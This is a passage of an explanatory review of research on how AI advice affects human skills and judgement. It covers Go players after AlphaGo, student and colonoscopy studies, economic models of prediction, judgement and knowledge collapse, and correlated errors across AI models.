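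AI is the most likely cause of at least part of the change, although the researchers could not see whether anyone was using it. Poorer reading could explain the worse test results, since word problems require reading and PISA's reading scores were falling over the same years. But it cannot explain why students got more word problems right when unsupervised, or why they went back to spending the usual time on them under supervision.

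### Surveys and brain recordings

Three much-quoted studies from 2025 provide weaker evidence. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues asked 319 knowledge workers, such as analysts and teachers, for examples of how they used AI in their jobs. Workers who had more confidence in the AI reported thinking less critically about the task, while those with more confidence in themselves reported thinking more critically. The survey is useful evidence about how people feel they work with AI, but it did not test anyone's thinking. A person who puts less effort into a routine e-mail has not necessarily lost any ability.

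Michael Gerlich's *AI Tools in Society* found that people who used AI more scored lower on critical thinking, with a correlation of about −0.68 among 666 people in Britain. The data come from a single point in time, so they fit equally well with weaker thinkers using AI more. The size of the correlation is also a reason for caution, because it is more than twice the correlation between IQ and the tendency to resist an easy answer, and psychologists measure IQ far more carefully. Questionnaires can inflate correlations when people describe both their habits and their abilities in one sitting.

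For *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues recorded the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no tool. The ChatGPT group showed the weakest connections between brain areas, and after the first session most of them could not correctly quote a sentence from their own essay. This is unsurprising, since people remember little of a text they did not write. In a later session designed to look for a lasting effect, people who had used ChatGPT wrote without it and people who had used no tool wrote with it, but only 18 people took part.

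Other researchers are wary of all three studies. Shen and Tamkin note that surveys like Lee's and Gerlich's may not show cause and effect. Liu and colleagues describe Gerlich's evidence as correlational and Kosmyna's as limited by its small sample.

### Go before and after AlphaGo

Professional players of the board game Go have become better at judging positions since computer programs became stronger than them. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. Choosing a move takes judgement, as in chess. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the former world champion Lee Sedol, and other superhuman programs followed in 2017.

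Shin, Kim and colleagues, in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023), graded more than 5.8 million moves that professionals had played between 1950 and 2021, using the first 60 moves of each game. For each position, a program called KataGo chose its own best move and estimated the chance of winning after that move and after the player's. The researchers turned the difference into a decision quality index:

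index = 100 − (chance of winning after the AI's move − chance of winning after the player's move)

If the AI's move would give a 56 per cent chance of winning and the player's move gives 52 per cent, the player loses four percentage points and the index is 96. A player whose moves were always as good as the AI's would score 100.

The index barely changed for 66 years and then rose sharply after 2016. The analysis took account of who was playing, so the arrival of stronger players does not explain the rise. For most moves, the gain was about 0.6 percentage points in the chance of winning. Each player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so a player who improves by that much on every one of them becomes about 18 percentage points more likely to win against an opponent who has not improved.

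#### More than memorising

Players could have achieved this by learning the machine's moves by heart, much as a pupil copies an answer. Shin and colleagues tested that in several ways:

- They removed the roughly 40 per cent of moves that matched the AI's choice. The remaining moves had improved too, although nobody could have memorised them as the AI's best.
- They looked at later stages of the game. By move 21, 99 per cent of games had reached a sequence that nobody had played before, so players could not have learned the right reply in advance. Their moves still improved up to about move 50.
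- They looked at replies to an opponent who had just departed from the AI's preferred line. A player who had memorised only that line would have been lost, but these replies had improved as well.

Players also became more inventive. In each game, the researchers found the first move that made the sequence different from every earlier game on record, and after 2016 this move came earlier in the game. Such moves had been about 0.6 points worse than other moves before 2016, but were only about 0.1 points worse afterwards. The pattern hardly changed when the researchers added 600,000 moves by the AI to the record, so players were not just repeating the AI's novelties.

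These tests make it very unlikely that players were only memorising, but they do not prove that the programs caused the whole improvement. Every professional could use the programs, so there is no comparison group. The index also measures play by a machine's standards, and people who study with similar machines may learn to favour the same moves. That matters less in Go than elsewhere, because those moves win games. Still, a rise that begins just when the programs arrived, after 66 flat years, would be hard to explain in any other way.

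Sukwoong Choi and colleagues found a similar improvement in *How Does AI Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2022), which examined about 750,000 moves from before and after the release of a strong Go program. Younger players improved more than older ones. Less skilled professionals improved more than the best, but among Kenyan business owners, the weaker ones did worse with AI advice. Even a weak Go professional is an expert who can replay a position many times to find out why one move is better than another, while a shopkeeper can try a price cut only once under the same conditions.

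### Studying an answer or taking it

The obvious explanation for the contrast is that Go players study the machine's moves and then have to compete without it, while many chatbot users take an answer without studying it. Lee Sedol said after losing, "AlphaGo made me realize that I must study Go more." Baseball umpires improved in a similar way, by making each call themselves and reviewing the machine's assessment after the game.

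If this is right, ordinary learners should also benefit from AI when they use it to understand something, but learn little when it does the work for them. An experiment with 211 American undergraduates fits that prediction (Contractor and Reyes, 2026, *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*). Students had up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Half could use any AI they liked. On a test without AI straight afterwards, those students scored 6.7 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3 per cent. A week later they were still 5.1 points ahead.

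These students most often asked the AI to explain concepts. They spent 12 per cent less time on writing than the others and 10 per cent more on reading and searching. Those who mainly had the AI write for them produced better essays at first, but the advantage was gone a week later, when everyone wrote without it. Some students with AI access broke the rules on the first test, though Contractor and Reyes estimate that this explains at most a modest part of the gain.

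The kind of learning probably matters too. Students can pick up facts about gene editing by reading a good explanation, but they learn to solve equations mainly by solving them. Writing may fall in between. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial by Fan and colleagues in which ChatGPT improved its users' essays but made no detectable difference to what they learned.

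The Turkish tutor is a harder test of the explanation, because researchers assigned it at random and pupils could not easily get answers from it. It removed the harm, as the explanation predicts. But pupils with the tutor learned no more than those with a textbook, even though they solved more than twice as much in practice. Hints may have spared them some of the effort they would have learned from, or four short sessions may have been too few to show a benefit.

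Other tutoring programs have done better. Brookings reviews four randomised trials of tutoring platforms with generative AI and reports learning gains in all of them. Small differences in design can matter. In the Mack Institute's *Research Spotlight*, Hamsa Bastani and Angel Chung describe a study in which they gave two groups of students the same AI tutor but tailored the order of questions to each student in one group. That group scored about 0.15 standard deviations higher in the final exam.

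Knowing they will have to perform alone is evidently not enough to make people study. The Turkish pupils knew that an exam would follow within the hour, and many of the college students on ALEKS were practising for a supervised test, yet both groups seem to have copied. Professional Go players are unusual because they chose the game, spent years on it and earned their living by winning. Most people who ask a chatbot about a pension have no such reason to work out why its answer is right.

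### When a lost skill matters

A lost skill does harm only when people have to work without the machine, or when they need the skill to notice its mistakes. The first kind of harm is easy to weigh against the gain. Suppose AI raises the share of patients in whom doctors find an adenoma by 8 percentage points when it is on, the average in 20 trials that Budzyń and colleagues cite, and lowers it by 6 points when it is off, as in Poland. The two effects cancel out when

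8 × share of colonoscopies with AI = 6 × share without AI

This happens when the AI is used in about 43 per cent of colonoscopies. A clinic that used it more often would find adenomas in more patients overall, and one that always used it would find them in fewer patients only when the system broke down. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular practice with the AI switched off to prepare for such failures.

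But the 8 points may be too high. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, suggests in Healthcare in Europe that doctors in the earlier trials may already have become worse at working without AI, which would have made the AI look better by comparison. In the Polish study, for example, doctors using the AI did 3 points better than they did without it, but still 3 points worse than they had done before it arrived. If the AI caused that whole decline, using it more often would never make up for the loss.

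## Economic models of judgement when machine advice is cheap

Experiments on AI advice usually follow people for hours, weeks or at most a few months. Economists use mathematical models to work out what might happen if nearly everybody used such advice for years, but the results are only as reliable as the models' assumptions. One model implies that some human judgement becomes more valuable when predictions are easy to get. Another implies that accurate advice can destroy the knowledge people share. In a third, every member of a group can improve while the group's decisions get worse.

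### Prediction and judgement

The economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb split a decision into prediction and judgement. Prediction means using known facts to fill in a missing one, such as whether a card payment is fraudulent. Judgement, in their narrow sense, means working out what each outcome is worth. Their *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (2019) uses the example of a bank. If the bank knows that a payment is fraudulent, it refuses the payment. If it is only 90 per cent sure, someone also has to work out how much harm comes from turning away an honest customer and how much comes from letting a thief through.

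*Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018) has a simpler version of the model, with one safe option and one risky one. Suppose a café owner can open as usual on Saturday and make £450, or take a stall at a festival. The stall makes £600 in dry weather and nothing in wet weather, and the two are equally likely. If she thinks carefully about the festival, she may discover something that lowers the stall's value in dry weather by £400, such as letting down a regular customer, or raises it by £400, such as the chance to win a new one.

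| What the owner discovers | Festival's value with no forecast | Her choice | Festival's value if the forecast is dry | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | £300 | Café | £600 | Festival |
| A hidden cost | £100 | Café | £200 | Café |
| A hidden gain | £500 | Festival | £1,000 | Festival |

With no forecast, she stays at the café unless she discovers a hidden gain, so looking for hidden costs does not help her. With a forecast of dry weather, she goes to the festival unless she discovers a hidden cost. If a hidden cost and a hidden gain each occur one time in five, a perfect forecast raises the value of being able to spot costs from nothing to £25 per decision and cuts the value of being able to spot gains from £10 to nothing.

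Judgement has become more valuable overall for somebody equally good at spotting both. Agrawal and colleagues show that this happens when the risky option's possible loss, relative to the safe option, is more than twice its possible gain. Here the loss is £450 and the gain is £150.

In the 2019 version, judgement takes time. Without a prediction, people may spend that time on situations that never arise. A prediction lets them concentrate on the situation that will. Better prediction therefore makes judgement more valuable when judgement is slow, but less valuable when it is so quick that people would have thought through every situation anyway.

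The 2018 paper also shows how some apparent over-reliance on machines could be sensible. If people judge less well as they oversee more decisions, they do best to leave the less important ones entirely to the machine, even though their attention would have improved each of those decisions.

#### When the machine learns to judge

Each time a person overrules a machine because of a hidden drawback, the decision becomes a training example for the machine. Agrawal and colleagues conjectured that prediction could gradually replace judgement in this way. They expected this to happen more slowly for rare events and for facts that people keep private, and noted that workers have a reason to sabotage the training of their replacements. In *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025) considered tools that replace skill at carrying out a task. Whether such tools make judgement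 more valuable depends on the type of judgement.

The 2018 model assumes that no machine can work out what outcomes are worth to a person. This is less plausible now that a chatbot can ask people about their aims and suggest how to weigh them. The model also assumes that human judgement is accurate, which its creators acknowledge is doubtful.

The papers from 2018 and 2019 contain no data to test the model. The experiment with Kenyan business owners is loosely consistent with it, since the weaker owners often followed advice to cut prices and may have missed the hidden cost, but the experiment was not designed to test the model. A direct test would give people forecasts of varying accuracy and measure whether skill at spotting hidden costs becomes more valuable as the forecasts improve.

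### Knowledge collapse

The people in that model think alone, so it leaves out what they learn from one another. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, put this at the centre of theirs. (Daron Acemoglu shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, for other work.) They make four main assumptions:

1. A good decision needs both general and specific knowledge. Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026), a summary from the research centre that published the paper, uses the example of an investor. General knowledge includes how shares and bonds differ, and specific knowledge includes how much risk this particular investor can bear.
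2. People acquire both kinds through the same effort. They benefit directly from the specific knowledge. The general knowledge adds a little to a stock that everybody shares, but each person's contribution is too small to affect their own decisions, so they ignore it when choosing how hard to work.
3. General knowledge goes out of date, as new diseases and new financial products appear.
4. AI gives people specific advice but adds nothing to general knowledge.

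Accurate advice replaces some of the effort people used to make, so they learn less and contribute less to the shared stock of knowledge. As that stock shrinks, specific knowledge becomes less useful because people understand less of what it means. This gives the next generation even less reason to learn.

The stock changes from one generation to the next by a simple rule. Precision here means the inverse of uncertainty, so an uncertainty of ½ is a precision of 2.

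next generation's uncertainty = 1 / (current precision + new contributions) + change in the world

Suppose the stock of knowledge has a precision of 1, people contribute another 1, and change in the world adds ½ to uncertainty, which is the inverse of precision. The combined precision of 2 gives an uncertainty of ½, which change raises to 1, so the next generation also starts with a precision of 1. If AI halves people's contributions, precision drops to 0.86 in the next generation and eventually settles at 0.78. This calculation holds contributions at half, but in the model they would keep falling as the stock shrank, and the outcome depends on how fast.

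#### When knowledge shrinks and when it collapses

Economists measure such responses by elasticity. If the elasticity of effort is 2, a 1 per cent fall in the reward for extra learning reduces effort by about 2 per cent. In this model, as AI advice improves, shared knowledge shrinks but does not disappear if the elasticity is below 4, and can collapse if it is above 4.

The figure of 4 comes from what happens when little knowledge is left. If an already small stock shrinks to a hundredth of its size, keeping it at that level takes only a ten-thousandth of the earlier effort. With an elasticity of 2, people's effort falls to a hundredth, which is more than enough for the stock to recover. With an elasticity of 6, effort falls to a millionth, and the stock keeps shrinking towards zero.

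When the elasticity is above 4, a society can keep its shared knowledge only if it starts with enough of it and AI advice is not too accurate. Otherwise, it loses all of it in the long run. More accurate advice raises the starting amount needed, and beyond a certain accuracy no starting amount is enough. The change is abrupt, so a slight improvement in the advice can move a society from a large stock of knowledge towards none.

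#### The best accuracy

Welfare in this model means the value of people's decisions minus the burden of their effort. More accurate advice always helps the people who receive it first, but it leaves later generations with less shared knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues show that, under a technical condition, long-run welfare rises with accuracy up to some point and then falls. That point can be zero, in which case any AI advice does harm in the long run. Long-run welfare is therefore highest when advice is less accurate than AI could make it.

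Where collapse is possible, the best accuracy may be uncomfortably close to the dangerous one. For a society that shares knowledge extremely well, their formula implies that the ratio of the two approaches

best accuracy / accuracy that causes collapse = elasticity / (elasticity + 1)

The ratio is 80 per cent at an elasticity of 4 and 90 per cent at 9. A regulator who aimed for the best accuracy but overshot by a quarter could cause the collapse.

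They propose deliberately making AI advice less accurate. If knowledge has already run low, a regulator would first switch off the advice until people had rebuilt that knowledge, then permanently cap the advice's accuracy. In the model, better sharing of what people learn always raises welfare and makes collapse less likely.

#### Objections to the model

Kallel and El Louadi (2026) point out in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, the fullest published reply, that nobody has measured the elasticity the result depends on. They expect it to be low among doctors, lawyers and engineers, whose licences, reputations and legal liability give them other reasons to keep learning. Acemoglu and colleagues make a similar point about compulsory medical training.

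To work out the elasticity, we need to know how far the reward for effort fell as well as how far effort fell. Students on the mathematics website ALEKS came to spend 31 per cent less time on word problems, but nobody knows how far AI had reduced their reward for doing them. The elasticity would be about 3.5, close to the danger zone, if the reward fell by a tenth, but only about 0.5 if it fell by half. Kallel and El Louadi propose comparing firms that adopt AI at different times, but admit that this would measure people's response to AI rather than the elasticity in the model.

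The people in the model are also all alike, and none of them produces general knowledge for its own sake. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, compares the experts missing from the model to the grandmothers who help feed and teach the young in hunter-gatherer societies. Senior doctors and scholars may keep checking knowledge and passing it on whatever AI does to the private reward for learning. A steady contribution from even a few such people would keep the stock of general knowledge above zero. But beginners must eventually replace these experts, and the CFA Institute essay cites evidence that firms adopting AI hire fewer junior staff.

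The assumption that AI adds nothing to general knowledge looks weakest. Kallel and El Louadi give the example of AlphaFold, an AI system whose predictions of protein shapes are now part of biologists' shared knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues extend their model by adding a steady flow of machine discoveries. The stock of general knowledge then never reaches zero, although more accurate advice still reduces it.

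That extension, however, keeps the flow of discoveries fixed while the advice improves. If better AI also discovers more, shared knowledge could grow. In the example above, machines that contributed the missing half would keep precision at 1. Acemoglu and colleagues reply, in effect, that AI discovers most reliably where a machine can check the result, as in games and mathematical proofs. A better way to run a small clinic is much harder to check.

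In the model, specific advice also has no value to someone who lacks general knowledge. This assumption is too strong for much everyday advice, since the right antibiotic works for a patient who has never heard of bacteria. If people can benefit from advice they do not understand, losing shared knowledge would harm them less than the model implies.

Kallel and El Louadi doubt the remedy as well, because no company wants to make its own product worse and countries would struggle to agree on a limit. They also note that fears of mental decline from new tools go back to Socrates, who warned in Plato's *Phaedrus* that writing would make learners forgetful. They give this history little weight, because writing and printing stored and spread people's reasoning, while AI can do the reasoning itself.

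#### What the data show

The best-supported step of the argument is that people share less when they can ask AI. On Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions in public, questions fell by about a quarter relative to similar sites in the six months after ChatGPT came out. Acemoglu and colleagues also cite a study that found people read and wrote less on Wikipedia about subjects that ChatGPT handles well.

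Fewer public questions do not necessarily mean less shared knowledge, because some of the missing questions may have repeated old ones, and programmers may now solve problems in private chats or on company websites. These studies do not show that the stock of general knowledge has shrunk, that decisions have got worse as a result, or that any real AI system has passed the level of accuracy that is best. Kallel and El Louadi also predict that AI's advice will get worse as public knowledge shrinks. Testing that prediction would help to assess their version of the model, but not the basic model of Acemoglu and colleagues, which holds the accuracy of advice fixed.

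The CFA Institute essay cites the model in warning that widespread use of AI can produce a collapse, but omits the condition about elasticity. Without an estimate of that elasticity, the model can't be used as a forecast, but it does give a reason to measure how much people still learn and share.

### Shared errors

Even if everybody keeps learning, a group can become less accurate when all its members take the same advice. Suppose nine people vote on a yes-or-no question, and each is right 70 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right about 90 per cent of the time, because five or more of them are rarely wrong at once. If all nine instead follow an AI that is right 80 per cent of the time, each member's accuracy rises by 10 percentage points, but the group's falls from about 90 to 80 per cent.

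The loss depends on how many people follow the AI. In this table, the others keep voting independently.

| Members who follow the AI | Majority is right |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90.1% |
| 1 | 91.5% |
| 2 | 90.6% |
| 3 | 87.5% |
| 4 | 83.2% |
| 5 or more | 80.0% |

If one person follows the AI, the group's decisions improve slightly, because the AI then acts as a ninth voter who is more accurate than the other eight. Once five people follow it, the others cannot outvote it. A committee would therefore do better to give the AI a single vote than to let every member consult it first.

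This result would reverse if the AI were right more than about 90 per cent of the time, because it would then beat the independent majority even if everyone copied it. It could also reverse because real people's errors are seldom independent. If all nine people had the same training and always made the same mistakes, their majority would be right only 70 per cent of the time, and following the AI would raise that to 80 per cent.

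#### One algorithm for every employer

Shared errors also matter when decisions are made separately rather than by vote. Suppose that nine employers each wrongly reject 30 per cent of suitable candidates. If their errors are independent, all nine reject about one suitable candidate in 50,000. If they all use the same algorithm, which wrongly rejects only 20 per cent, each employer makes fewer mistakes, but all nine reject the same one in five suitable candidates.

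Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that employers can lose as well. In their model, two firms hire from the same pool of candidates, and each can rank them with its own evaluator or with a shared algorithm that is more accurate than either evaluator. As in the prisoner's dilemma, each firm can do better by using the algorithm whatever the other does, yet the two can end up with worse hires overall than if both had used their own evaluators. When both use the algorithm, the firm that chooses second has to take the next candidate in the same flawed ranking, whereas its own evaluator would have given it an independent opinion. If the algorithm is accurate enough, though, both firms are better off using it.

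#### Different models, similar answers

Consulting different chatbots may not avoid the problem, because the answers of different models are converging, according to the CFA Institute essay. The essay cites *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) by Liwei Jiang and colleagues, who found that models from different companies often give much the same answer to open-ended requests. When they asked for a metaphor about time, most of the answers compared time to a river or a weaver.

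Language models' similar mistakes can do more harm than their similar metaphors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models. In one set of test results, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. On a question with four options, two models choosing wrong answers at random would agree only a third of the time. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so people would probably agree more than a third of the time too. More worryingly, the most accurate models made especially similar mistakes, even when different companies built them.

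Kim and colleagues also simulated a hiring market with these models and found effects in line with the theory of monoculture. The simulation tests part of the theory, but with models making the decisions instead of people. Evidence on people who take advice from AI comes mostly from creative work. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser found in 2024 that writers who got story ideas from a language model wrote stories that readers rated more highly but that were more alike. A story has no right answer, so the experiment cannot show whether AI advice makes a group less accurate.

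Specialised AI systems might keep people from all making the same errors. In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues modelled what happens when AI systems learn from people's beliefs and then influence them. Systems that each covered one subject or community improved learning, but replacing them with a single global system made it worse on at least one subject. This result is also theoretical.

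Researchers could test how AI advice affects human judgement by running a noise audit like Kahneman's with and without the advice. If they used cases whose outcomes are known, they could score the majority's verdict as well as each person's. Most experiments on AI advice score only individuals, so the nine voters who copied the AI would count as a success.
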